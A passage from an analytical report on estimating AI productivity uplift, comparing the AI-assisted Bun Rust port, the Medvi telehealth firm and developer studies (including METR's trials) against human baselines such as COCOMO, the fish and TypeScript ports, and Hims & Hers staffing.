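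Boehm's constants also come from projects of the 1960s and 1970s, and programmers have since gained better languages, fast machines of their own and free libraries. Using the constants today wrongly attributes the gains from all of these to AI. The constants fit Sumner's own earlier work badly. He wrote the first version of Bun alone in a year, before AI could help, and it already included a package manager, a test runner and a web server client. For 12 person-months, the organic formula gives about 4,600 lines, but a program with that many parts must have been far longer.

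Another problem is that wordier code raises the formula's estimate. The merge added 1,009,272 lines to Bun, nearly twice the 535,496 lines of the Zig original. Using the larger count raises the organic estimate from 1,760 to about 3,420 person-months, although the program does the same job. An AI system that wrote longer code would therefore seem to replace more people. Even the Zig count may overstate the labour needed. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, quotes Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, as calling the old code "hacks on top of hacks". If Kelley is right, a more careful team would have had less to write.

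The basic version of Boehm's formula came within a factor of two of the actual labour on only about 60% of his own 63 projects. The formula gives no way to calculate how much larger the error is for a project unlike those. Finding out requires testing it on a port that people have already finished.

### Ports that people did by hand

Fish, a program for typing commands to a computer, provides one. Volunteers began moving it from C++ to Rust in early 2023. The port took 14 months, and seven people did most of the work, according to the project's own account, *Fish 4.0* (2024). Linuxiac's *Fish Shell 4.0* gives the size as 57,000 lines of C++, which became 75,000 lines of Rust.

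Seven people working full time for 14 months would be 98 person-months, but these seven were unpaid, worked in their free time, and also released a new C++ version during the port. If they averaged a quarter of full time, the port took about 25 person-months; at a tenth, it took about 10. The number of contributors to count is also uncertain. The seven are those with at least ten commits to the Rust files, while a tally in a discussion that SteveHawk27 started lists 2,604 commits by more than 200 authors. Most of the 200 probably contributed very little, but the 98 person-months exclude their time.

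Boehm's organic formula estimates that 57,000 lines would take about 168 person-months. That is 1.7 times the most that the seven could have worked, and nearly seven times the quarter-time figure. So for the one human port with a known size, duration and core team, the formula's estimate is too high, and could easily be five or more times the actual effort.

Bun has 9.4 times as many lines as fish had. If labour grows in proportion to lines of code, porting Bun the way the volunteers ported fish would take about 920 person-months if they worked full time, 230 if they worked quarter time and 92 if they worked a tenth of full time. Using Boehm's organic exponent raises the quarter-time estimate from 230 to 257.

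Some differences between the two projects make these figures too high for Bun. The fish developers replaced their program piece by piece so that it kept working, which required a lot of temporary code to connect the C++ and Rust parts. Some of them were learning Rust as they went. They had considered rewriting everything at once, but the program would have been unusable for months, and they feared they might never finish. Sumner could rewrite Bun all at once because it was unusable for only days. So part of the AI's advantage was that it made the all-at-once method practical. That method takes less work than the gradual one, which an equally skilled human team might have had to use.

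Microsoft's port of the TypeScript compiler to the Go language resembles Bun more closely, because paid specialists did the work and aimed to reproduce an existing program exactly. Lead designer Anders Hejlsberg made the first prototype in August 2024, according to 2ality's *A closer look at the details behind the Go port* (2025). The port still lacked some features when Microsoft (2025) announced it in March 2025, and that December Microsoft's *Progress on TypeScript 7* (2025) still described how the team would finish it. *Why Microsoft Chose Go to Rewrite TypeScript*, a blog post about a conference talk, puts the code at 150,000 lines.

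Bun is about 3.6 times that size. No figure is available for the size of the team, so only the labour per engineer can be calculated. It was 16 months up to December 2025, which scales to 57 months at Bun's size. If the team had five full-time engineers, the scaled total would be 286 person-months, and if it had ten, 571. Some of the original 16 months went on new features, such as using several processor cores at once, which a plain port would not need.

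Even without a team size, the TypeScript port is a useful check on Sumner's estimate. Microsoft writes that its team worked on the port for more than a year. Scaled to Bun's size, even one engineer working full time for a year would come to 43 person-months, and Sumner allowed 36 for the whole job. His estimate is probably too low, unless a line of Zig is much easier to port than a line of the TypeScript compiler. The fish developers also guessed too low, with a "handwaving" estimate of half a year for a port that took 14 months. Controlled trials of developers' time estimates show how common such errors are.

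The table compares each of these baselines with the same AI-assisted figures, using half a person-month of Sumner's time for the labour ratio and $170,000 for the cost ratio.

| Baseline for Bun | Person-months | Labour ratio | Cost ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sumner's estimate | 36 | 72 | 2 |
| TypeScript, one full-time engineer | 57 | 114 | 3 |
| Fish, volunteers at a tenth of full time | 92 | 184 | 5 |
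| Fish, volunteers at a quarter | 230 | 460 | 14 |
| TypeScript, five full-time engineers | 286 | 571 | 17 |
| Fish, volunteers at full time | 920 | 1,840 | 54 |
| COCOMO, organic | 1,760 | 3,520 | 104 |
| COCOMO, embedded | 6,770 | 13,540 | 398 |

A range of roughly 60 to 300 person-months seems defensible. The low end assumes that Microsoft had at least one engineer on the port at all times. The high end assumes that it had about five, or that the fish volunteers each gave a quarter of a working week. The labour ratio is then between 120 and 600, which is very large but at most a sixth of what COCOMO gives.

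The human figures may be too low for two reasons. First, coding assistants were available throughout both ports, so if the fish and TypeScript developers used them, unassisted people would have needed longer. Second, both ports succeeded. Teams that abandon a port rarely publish its size and duration, so the average attempt probably takes more work per finished line than these two did.

Bun's own early history may provide a better baseline than either. Bun began in 2021 as Sumner's hand translation of part of esbuild, a Go program, into Zig, so the same engineer has done the same kind of work without AI. If the early history of the code shows how many lines he ported and how long it took, we could calculate a human rate without guessing about part-time volunteers or the size of Microsoft's team. However, he has had five years of practice since then and wouldn't be as slow today.

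### Which day counts as the end

All of these ratios count work only up to 14 May, when the tests passed, but the stable release came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Sumner had promised it for 7 July, and Piirainen lists the dates that slipped after that. Five people, including jarred and ciro, signed the release announcement, *Bun 1.4* (2026). If all five had spent those 14 weeks finishing the port, the AI-assisted port would have taken nearly 17 person-months instead of half of one.

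Fish had a similar delay. Its developers spent what they called the "second 90%" of the work on testing, and the beta came out almost two years after the start. If they worked a quarter of full time over those two years, scaling up to Bun's size gives about 395 person-months. Compared with Bun's 17 person-months, that is a labour ratio of 24, down from 460 when both projects are counted only to the end of the port.

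The true ratio at release is almost certainly higher than 24, since the Bun team spent much of the summer on new features, including image processing and a built-in browser. The Rust version was also in use well before August. Anthropic put it into Claude Code, its own programming tool, on 17 June. Prisma, a database company, launched a test service on a preview version because it no longer had a connection failure that kept occurring with the Zig version. The port was good enough for both companies weeks before the stable release, which took 109 days rather than 11.

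## Company statistics as the baseline: revenue per employee

Few companies publish anything like Bun's version log, but those listed on a stock exchange report their revenue and headcount every year. Dividing one by the other gives revenue per employee. If a small firm has revenue R and n people, and a reference company has revenue R₀ and N₀ employees, then

$$N_{\text{unassisted}}=\frac{R}{R_0/N_0}, \qquad U=\frac{R/n}{R_0/N_0}.$$

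The first expression gives the number of people the reference company would employ to earn the small firm's revenue, which is supposedly the number of staff the small firm has replaced. The calculation takes a minute and uses public figures, but it treats a dollar of sales as a unit of work and assumes that a company with a sixth of the revenue needs a sixth of the staff.

### Two brothers and 2,442 employees

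Medvi sells weight-loss drugs online to Americans. Matthew Gallagher started it at his house in Los Angeles in September 2024, and his brother Elliot is its only other employee. The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion company* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times profile, puts Medvi's 2025 sales at $401 million, its net profit at $65 million and its customers at 250,000. Gallagher used AI to write the website's code and text, make advertisements, answer customers and connect his software systems.

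The profile compares Medvi with Hims & Hers, an older company that also sells prescription drugs online. Hims & Hers' *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the U.S. securities regulator, gives revenue of $2.348 billion for 2025 and 2,442 employees at the end of the year, or about $961,000 each. Medvi's revenue was $200.5 million for each brother. The uplift ratio is therefore 209, and the brothers have apparently replaced 417 people. (If output grew as headcount to the power 0.8, a company with Medvi's revenue would need 268 of Hims's employees rather than 417.)

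Hims's figures are more reliable than Medvi's because Hims publishes audited accounts, while Medvi is private and publishes none. The Times had access to Medvi's financial records to verify its revenue and profit, which is better evidence than a founder's claim. In *The back story behind the first “$1.8 Billion” dollar “AI Company”*, the AI critic Marcus reports that a friend of his still doubts the revenue. The $401 million is probably about right, but its reliability depends on the newspaper's check.

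The $1.8 billion in the headline is a forecast of 2026 sales. Gallagher told the Times that the company was taking in more than $3 million a day, or about $1.1 billion a year, so reaching the forecast would require substantial growth. Dividing the forecast by Hims's 2025 revenue per employee gives a ratio of 936, more than four times the ratio for sales already made.

### The people Medvi pays

Other companies do most of the work of getting Medvi's drugs to patients. CareValidate sells what the Times calls a telehealth-in-a-box kit, with software that connects patients to doctors and pharmacies. Medvi uses CareValidate and a similar supplier, OpenLoop Health, for doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance. The two suppliers also took over customer calls after Medvi's chatbot had passed more than 1,000 of them to Gallagher's phone. Gallagher pays two contract engineers, a law firm, an accounting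 firm and agencies that buy advertising. Telecare Aware's *NY Times’ highly questionable but glowing–and viral–portrait of AI-created GLP-1 e-prescriber* (2026) remarks that he did only the marketing and selling himself, though it quotes him as saying that "maybe 30%" of the advertising ran through affiliates, who promote a product for a commission.

Hims does more of this itself. It owns pharmacies that fill most of its prescriptions, and its employees include people who pack orders and answer customers. But it doesn't employ its American doctors either, because most states forbid ordinary companies from employing doctors. At the end of 2025, its 2,442 employees did not include the 1,586 medical providers (doctors, nurse practitioners and others) who worked on its platform through separate medical groups.

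Adding these providers only to Hims's headcount would distort the comparison further. A company with Medvi's revenue would then need 688 people, and the ratio would rise from 209 to 344. Medvi's patients need prescriptions too, so providers should be counted for both companies, just as the Maven comparison needed to count support staff by the same rule in 2003 and in the exercise.

Nobody has published how many people at Medvi's suppliers work on its orders. We can make a rough estimate by assuming that those suppliers need as many providers per dollar of sales as Hims does, since Medvi's website and chatbots have little effect on how long a consultation takes. That gives 271 providers. With the brothers and the two engineers, the AI-assisted side has 275 people, and the ratio is 688 / 275, or 2.5.

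Counting pharmacists, packers and call handlers reduces the ratio further. If a third of Hims's employees do such work, Medvi's suppliers need another 139 people, and the ratio is about 1.7. That share is a guess, but operations and support account for about a third of Hims's operating costs apart from advertising. These figures count every provider as full-time, and many probably work part-time. If each provider works a quarter of a full-time week, the ratio becomes 6.8 without the pharmacists, packers and call handlers, and 2.3 with them.

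A ratio of about 2 for the whole chain understates how much AI increased what Gallagher could do himself, because most of the people now in the count do work that his AI tools barely touched. A comparison limited to the functions he kept would be more informative. In 2025, Hims spent $149 million on technology and development and about $121 million on marketing, excluding the advertising itself. Scaled down to Medvi's revenue, the two together come to $46 million. If all of that paid for staff at $200,000 each, it would employ about 230 people. Medvi had four, which gives a ratio of 58. If Medvi's advertising agencies had 20 people working on its account, counting them would reduce the ratio to just under 10.

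Even these ratios are probably too high. Some of Hims's technology spending pays for software licences and hosting, and some pays for the medical records system its doctors use, which Medvi gets from its suppliers. Hims also sells in several countries and treats many more conditions than Medvi does.

CareValidate's other clients might make a much better baseline. It sells the same package to other companies, employers and retailers, and some of them presumably run their marketing and websites with ordinary staff. They would be using the same doctors and pharmacies in the same year, so a difference in staff per order would be some evidence of how Medvi works rather than of what it buys from outside.

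### Value added

Economists have a standard way to keep a firm from getting credit for its suppliers' work. *Value added* is revenue minus everything the firm buys from other firms. What remains pays the firm's own employees, its taxes and its owners:

$$\text{value added}=\text{revenue}-\text{purchases}\approx\text{pay}+\text{profit}+\text{depreciation}+\text{taxes}.$$

Value added per employee suits Medvi because it excludes the doctors' and pharmacies' contribution from the output, so there is no need to count them as staff. Medvi's value added was its profit of about $65 million, plus whatever it paid Elliot and any taxes. The profit alone comes to about $32.5 million per brother, compared with $200.5 million in revenue per brother.

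Hims's value added is harder to estimate because its annual report does not give total pay. Operating profit, depreciation, shares given to staff and the related payroll tax come to $302 million. If cash pay and benefits average $100,000 per employee, value added is about $546 million, or $224,000 per employee. Subtracting only advertising and the cost of products and services sold from revenue gives a higher estimate of $935 million, or $383,000 per employee. This estimate is probably too high because it counts spending on software, consultants and card processing as value Hims produced itself.

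| Measure of output | Unassisted people | AI-assisted people | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forecast 2026 sales, employees only | 1,872 | 2 | 936 |
| 2025 sales, employees only | 417 | 2 | 209 |
| 2025 value added, lower estimate for Hims | 290 | 2 | 145 |
| 2025 value added, higher estimate for Hims | 170 | 2 | 85 |
| 2025 sales, medical providers on both sides | 688 | 275 | 2.5 |
| The same, with pharmacy and support staff | 688 | 414 | 1.7 |

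Using value added instead of revenue reduces the ratio from 209 to between 85 and 145. This is a smaller correction than one might expect when 84% of Medvi's revenue goes on costs, because value added includes profit. Medvi kept 16.2% of its sales as profit, and Hims kept 5.5%. If competition forced Medvi's profit margin down to 5.5%, its value added would be $22 million and the ratio would be between 29 and 49, although the brothers would be doing the same work with the same tools.

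### What else revenue measures

Differences in price affect the comparison. Medvi earned about $1,600 per customer in 2025, while Hims earned about $935 per subscriber. Medvi sold mainly weight-loss drugs, which are expensive, while most of Hims's American revenue came from other products. If output is measured in customers instead of dollars, Medvi's 250,000 customers correspond to 243 Hims employees, and the ratio is 122. That ratio may still be too high, because Medvi's 250,000 may include people who have stopped buying, while Hims counts only current subscribers.

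Medvi also opened when many Americans wanted cheap weight-loss drugs without visiting a doctor. The same two people with the same software would have sold far less of a product that few people wanted.

Some of the revenue may have come from advertising that a careful company would not have run. The Times describes before-and-after photographs with altered faces, and a display of media logos that implied news coverage Medvi had not received. News Anyway's *MEDVi's Billion-Dollar Lie* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, sent Medvi a warning letter on 20 February 2026 over claims that implied FDA approval and a false claim that Medvi made the drugs itself. The article also says that reviewers found more than 5,000 active Medvi advertisements under the names of doctors who seem not to exist. It is not a strong source, but if it is right, part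 of the apparent uplift comes from work that Medvi did not do. A careful company would need staff to check its claims, and it would lose the sales that false claims bring in.

Hims is an imperfect comparison because it discloses two FDA warning letters of its own from September 2025, when the agency wrote to about 50 companies over their promotion of similar drugs. But its 2,442 employees include people who deal with such letters.

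Other Hims employees were working on future sales. The company was preparing a factory, not yet in commercial production, to make peptides, the class of molecule that includes the weight-loss drugs. It also bought companies in July and November 2025, so its year-end headcount includes all their staff but its revenue includes only a few months of their sales. The average headcount for the year would probably be lower and would reduce the ratio. Some of the 2,442 employees may also have had too little to do. Gallagher's previous company, which sold watches by subscription, hired 60 people while he pursued growth, and it never made a profit.

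The ratio could also be too low, because Hims's staff may already use AI, as the fish and TypeScript developers may have done.

### Why the firm was in the newspaper

People analysed Medvi because its numbers were astonishing. Kobie Fuller, an investor who has advised Gallagher, called it "an extreme example" in the same profile. Thousands of other people have presumably started businesses with the same AI tools and sold very little, and no reporter has calculated their revenue per employee.

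Chance alone can produce a large ratio when a firm is chosen for its success. Suppose 10,000 two-person firms are equally good at using AI, but the natural logarithm of their sales has a standard deviation of 1.5. A firm one standard deviation above the middle would sell about 4.5 times as much as the median firm, and the top firm would sell about 265 times as much. The spread is invented, but sales of new companies do vary enormously. A fair estimate would start from every firm that adopted AI tools in a given month, including those that closed.

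Very small firms also reached enormous scale before AI chatbots were available to help. WhatsApp had 55 employees and about 450 million monthly users when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2014 for about $19 billion. That is roughly 8 million users per employee, about 8,000 times Hims's number of subscribers per employee. Yet WhatsApp's 2013 revenue was only $10.2 million, or $185,000 per employee, so by that measure its staff were a fifth as productive as Hims's. Instagram had 13 employees and no revenue when Facebook offered $1 billion for it in 2012.

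WhatsApp's users sent messages over networks that telephone companies had built, and Instagram rented its servers from Amazon. Both companies relied on other firms' employees, as Medvi does. Ratios in the hundreds or thousands can therefore come from outsourcing and from software that costs little to copy, so a large ratio alone is not evidence of what AI contributed.

### Ceilings and staffing tables

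Company statistics are more useful for setting a rough ceiling. Hims does nearly everything that Medvi does, and a good deal more, with its own staff, so 417 is a plausible upper limit on the number of Hims-style employees Medvi could have replaced. A claim of 2,000 would need an explanation. The ceiling depends on the reference company, though. A chain of clinics that earned $200,000 per employee would raise it to about 2,000, so the reference should be the leanest established firm that does the same work.

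Official statistics can also show which occupations the estimated headcount should include. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers and publishes the share of jobs in each occupation for each industry. An evaluator can multiply those shares by the estimated headcount and check who does each job in the small firm. If pharmacists and their assistants held a fifth of the jobs in a comparable industry, they would make up 83 of the 417 estimated employees. An evaluator who found none of them at Medvi would know to look for a supplier that does their work.

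These tables list people under the employer who pays them, so an industry that contracts out its cleaning or its call centres appears to need no cleaners or call handlers. The Bureau's employment requirements tables deal with this by following purchases back through the economy. If e lists the jobs per dollar of output in each industry, A records what each industry buys from the others per dollar of output, and y is the final sale, the total number of jobs is

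$$L=e\,(y+Ay+A^2y+\dots)=e\,(I-A)^{-1}y.$$

The first term counts jobs in the industry that makes the sale, the second counts jobs at its suppliers, and the third counts jobs at the suppliers' suppliers. Because the resulting baseline covers the whole chain, it has to be compared with a headcount for the whole chain on the AI-assisted side. It also describes the average firm in each industry, and a business that sells prescriptions over the internet may have little in common with the average drug seller.

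## Developers with and without AI: a firm's own past and METR's trials

A company can avoid some of these mismatches by using its own past as the baseline, because last year it sold much the same products and employed many of the same people. Software companies' version-control logs are especially good records for this purpose.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from an unnamed software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A *pull request* is a set of changes that a developer proposes to a program. Colleagues usually review it, and if they accept it, someone merges it into the main version.

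The researchers collected 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used AI tools each month. Monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The company's own measure, which excludes unmerged pull requests but includes engineers who produced nothing that month, rose by a factor of 2.31. By both measures, the company reached its target ten months after announcing it.

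These are ratios of output at equal headcount. If output grows in proportion to staff, 100 developers in April 2026 did the work of 209 a year earlier. With a scaling exponent of 0.8, they did the work of about 251.

### What changed besides the AI

The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were active, so comparing totals would attribute growth from hiring to AI. Dividing by the number of developers corrects for this, but the average can also change as people join or leave. He and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 246 developers who were active throughout and found that their output had risen 2.3-fold. So turnover doesn't explain the doubling, although those 246 had also had another year to learn the code.

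The effect of the mandate is harder to separate from the effect of the AI. Everyone heard about the mandate at the same time, and a target for the number of changes gives people a reason to raise that number, for instance by splitting one change into two. In a simple before-and-after comparison, any such splitting is counted as an effect of AI, along with the effects of everything else that changed at the company after June 2025.

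He and colleagues got around part of this problem because developers had started using AI in different months. Their main sample had 564 developers, of whom 451 appeared in the AI logs at some point and 113 never did. The researchers measured how each person's output changed after starting, and compared it with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. Suppose new users go from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while their colleagues go from 20 to 24. The factor credited to AI is then

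$$\frac{30/20}{24/20}=1.25$$

rather than 1.5. Simply comparing users with non-users would have been much worse, because the early adopters were already far more productive than everyone else before they had the tools.

With this method and a separate adjustment for each calendar month, the estimated gain from AI is a factor of 1.46 at the usage levels of April 2026. About 12% came when a developer started, and the rest built up with use. Dividing 2.09 by 1.46 leaves a factor of roughly 1.43 for everything that affected the whole company at once. (The division is only approximate, since the two figures average over developers in different ways.)

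Some of that 1.43 may also be due to AI. Better models reached the whole company at about the same time, and the monthly adjustment removes any gain that users and non-users shared. Of the 113 non-users, 36 had also submitted at least one pull request that the company had labelled as written by AI. Other versions of the analysis put the average effect of starting between 1.14 and 1.42, so the size of the gain is much less certain than its direction.

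The estimate could also be too high. Someone who started using AI and resolved to work harder in the same month would look like someone whom AI had made faster. He and colleagues found that extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. They found no sign that developers were splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. However, AI may write more lines for the same job, as it did in the Bun port.

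They advise reading their results as an upper bound on what other companies should expect, rather than as an industry average, because conditions at this company were unusually good. It set no limit on spending for AI tools, and much of its code was new. AI use raised output by 44% in repositories (the stores that hold each project's code) created since 2022. In older ones the increase was 12%, which could be due to chance. The bound doesn't apply to this company itself, where the true effect may well have been larger than 1.46.

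### Fewer people reading the code

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes stayed about the same, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But acceptance was no longer quite the same test of a change, because review had shifted toward software. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

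Multiplying these shares by the number of pull requests gives a rough idea of how much the uplift depends on the review:

| Monthly output per developer | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lines of code changed | 5,246 | 12,505 | 2.4 |
| Pull requests | 21.2 | 44.3 | 2.1 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 18.9 | 30.1 | 1.6 |
| Pull requests that a reviewer commented on | 8.3 | 9.3 | 1.1 |

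The figure of 2.1 is fair if the automated reviewers catch as many faults as people did. Otherwise, the company was partly making a different product, and the comparison fails the test of output matching. He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the new code will be to maintain, so they could not tell which is the case.

The cost of the tools affects the comparison less than it did for Bun. The company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, its main AI tool, in April 2026. If an engineer costs $10,000 a month, the cost per pull request fell from about $472 to $245, a factor of 1.9.

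### From lines of code to software that people use

The choice of output matters even more in a larger study. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared how their output changed.

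They studied autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, and two kinds of agent. One kind writes code while the programmer supervises, and the other works alone and returns a finished pull request. Together the tools raised the number of commits (saved changes, usually smaller than a pull request) by 180%. But releases, the packaged versions that users install, rose by only 30%.

| Output counted | Growth factor | Unassisted developers matching ten with AI |
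|---|---:|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 173 |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 39 |
| Commits | 2.8 | 28 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 25 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 15 |
| Releases | 1.3 | 13 |

The last column assumes that output grows in proportion to headcount. Under that assumption, ten developers with the same tools would replace 173 people or 13, depending on what the evaluator counts. A cost model that starts from lines of code uses the row most favorable to the AI-assisted team.

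Demirer and colleagues calculated the 180% gain by adding a 36% gain among people who took up autocomplete in 2022 to gains of 109% and 34% from the two kinds of agent in 2025. No single group of developers showed the full gain. Their percentages also give every developer equal weight, however little they produce. If one developer goes from 2 commits to 4 and another from 100 to 120, the average gain is 60%, but the two together produce 22% more.

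An organization's headcount depends on total output. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers gained 217% and the most active quarter gained 62%. Weighting the four quarters by their output before adoption reduces the 109% gain to about 70%.

Some of the gain may not be due to AI, because people tend to adopt new tools when they are about to do a lot of work. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Its adopters made 23% more commits. Docker itself may have caused some of that increase, so the bias is probably smaller than 23%.

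The researchers explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as review. If the earlier stage delivers g times as much and the human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

$$g'=\left[\theta g^{\rho}+(1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

Here θ is the weight of the material coming in, and ρ reflects how easily that material can stand in for human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with θ at 0.75 and ρ at −3, which means the material is a poor substitute for effort. Putting the measured 3.3-fold rise in lines of code through the five later stages gives 9.1% more releases, close to the 10.2% the researchers measured. An unlimited supply of code gives 9.4%, so in this model, increasing code output further would add almost nothing as long as people do the later stages by hand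 and have no more time for them.

The calculation leaves out the time that developers can move from writing code to reviewing it. Agents also do some of the later work. Releases rose by 20% among adopters of supervised agents, twice the gain from autocomplete.

The same group submitted 65% more pull requests. If releases rose in the same proportion to pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied, its 46% gain in pull requests would mean about 14% more releases. They had no release records to check this against.

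Even a released program is of little use if nobody installs it. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four app marketplaces. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces. The share of new App Store apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

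An evaluator who measured output by use would therefore find no uplift, which seems too harsh on the programmers. The new apps may be poor, or customers may not have had time to find them; Demirer and colleagues could not tell which. But use still matters when a small team claims to replace a large company, because the large company had customers.

### What developers believed

An experiment can remove the effects of the calendar and the mandate by randomly choosing which work gets AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes such a trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed tasks they wanted to do on large open-source programs they already worked on. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and then a random draw decided whether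 they could use AI. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they thought AI had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

That slowdown is now out of date. It was measured with the AI tools of early 2025, and the developers had worked on their programs for an average of five years, which left less for AI to help with. But their mistake about the effect of AI still matters, because many baselines rely on the same kind of judgement, in which someone finishes a job with AI and then estimates how long it would have taken without it.

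Suppose a task took 100 minutes with AI. If the developer believes AI saved 20% of the time, the task would have taken 125 minutes without it. Based on the measured effect, it would have taken 84 minutes. The baseline built on the developer's belief is therefore about 1.5 times too large, and so is any uplift ratio that uses it. Outside economists forecast a 39% saving, which would put the unassisted time at 164 minutes, nearly twice the 84 minutes based on the measured effect.

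The developers were better at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take without AI had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times, so they accounted for about a third of the variation. Individual forecasts could still be far off. One developer expected a task to take an hour without AI and finished it in 24 minutes.

Errors of that kind matter less when an evaluator adds up many tasks. If each estimate is typically off by 50% and the errors are independent, the total for 100 similar tasks is off by only about 5%. A bias that all the estimators share doesn't shrink as tasks are added, and it doesn't always run in the same direction. The fish developers guessed too low for their port, and Sumner probably did for Bun.

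Measured human times are scarcest for long tasks, where guessing is hardest. METR's January 2026 task suite, which it uses to estimate the length of tasks AI systems can complete, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Only five of them had times measured on people.

An evaluator can correct expert estimates by having people do a random sample of a project's tasks without AI and timing them. If experts estimate 1,000 person-months for the whole project and 40 for the sampled tasks, but those tasks take 28, the correction factor is 28/40, or 0.7, and the project estimate falls to 700. This works only for tasks that people can do separately, and it misses the time a large organization spends on coordination. It would still detect a shared bias as large as the one METR found.

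### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 METR (2026) announced that it would have to change the design because the results no longer reliably showed how AI affected these developers' work.

The estimates had moved in the expected direction. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The speed factors are therefore 1.22 and 1.04, though both intervals include no effect.

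METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

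Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks. Ten of them take 20 hours each without AI and 2 with it, like the ones that developer described, and the other 90 take 2 hours each without AI and 1.9 with it. All 100 take 380 hours without AI and 191 with it, a speedup of 2 times. If the developer holds back the ten long tasks, the trial would show a speedup of only 1.05 times.

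METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some developers. Someone who won't give up AI for $50 an hour might do so for $300, but a study of whole organizations would have to pay hundreds of people that rate.

Random assignment did not solve the other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had been assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. Some also produced work of different quality with AI, or chose different kinds of tasks because they had it.

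METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding work back, but whoever chooses them could make AI look better by picking tasks that suit it. METR also considered assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. It expects this would lead even more developers to refuse and make the results less precise.

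Another option is to ask people, though the first trial showed that their answers can be wrong. *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, an article from VibecodedThis, reproduces a METR chart in which technical workers say that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable in early 2026. (The article wrongly reports that the second trial never took place.) The chart doesn't contradict the first trial, because the value of work is not the same as speed. But the developers in that trial were also confident that AI had helped them, and there is no measured result to check the newer claim against.

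### What "without AI" means now

The comparison group of developers working without AI was already shrinking before METR's second trial. By the end of 2024, US programmers were writing about a third of new software functions with AI support, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. At He and colleagues' company, about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label by April 2026.

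Even the company's past included some AI use. Its logs for Cursor, an AI code editor, begin in February 2025, within the four months that serve as the baseline for the 2.09. The ratio therefore compares heavy use with light use rather than with none. If AI makes a team three times as productive and the comparison group 1.5 times as productive, the measured ratio is 2.

Demirer and colleagues took their comparison group from a year earlier because developers who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately. This works as long as the tool under study was not in use the year before. To study the agents of 2025, they used a comparison group from 2024, when agents were rare but autocomplete and chatbots were common, so the comparison measures what agents add to those older tools. For people who adopt a tool in 2026, agents were already in use the year before. Choosing an earlier year avoids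 agents but introduces other differences, as the comparison with the 2003 targeting cell did.

An evaluator therefore has to say which tools the unassisted side may use. METR's first trial banned generative AI but allowed search engines, some of which use AI in the background, and autocomplete that does not rely on a language model. A study of a new AI system might instead let the comparison group keep last year's tools. The measured effect would be smaller because it would show what the new system adds rather than what AI adds altogether.

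The baseline also depends on whether the unassisted organization has ever had AI. If the company in He and colleagues' study switched off its AI tools tomorrow, its developers would be out of practice, and its remaining reviewers would have to do work that software now does. It might produce less than it did in early 2025. That drop would show how much the company depends on AI, but an estimate based on it would overstate how many people an ordinary company needs to do the same work. A better baseline for that estimate is an organization whose staff and routines developed without the tools. In software, most of the evidence about such organizations is now in old records.

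## Recorded wargames and contests as the baseline

Records of decisions made before AI also exist. In a *wargame*, people take the roles of commanders or officials in an invented conflict, choose what to do, and learn the consequences from rules, computer models or umpires. If many teams have played the same scenario and the organizers kept records of their choices, an evaluator can give that scenario to an AI-assisted team and see where its choices fall among those of the earlier teams.

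*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a game that suits this purpose. In the study, 214 national security experts played it in 48 teams, and then AI models played it too.

### 48 teams and a crisis near Taiwan

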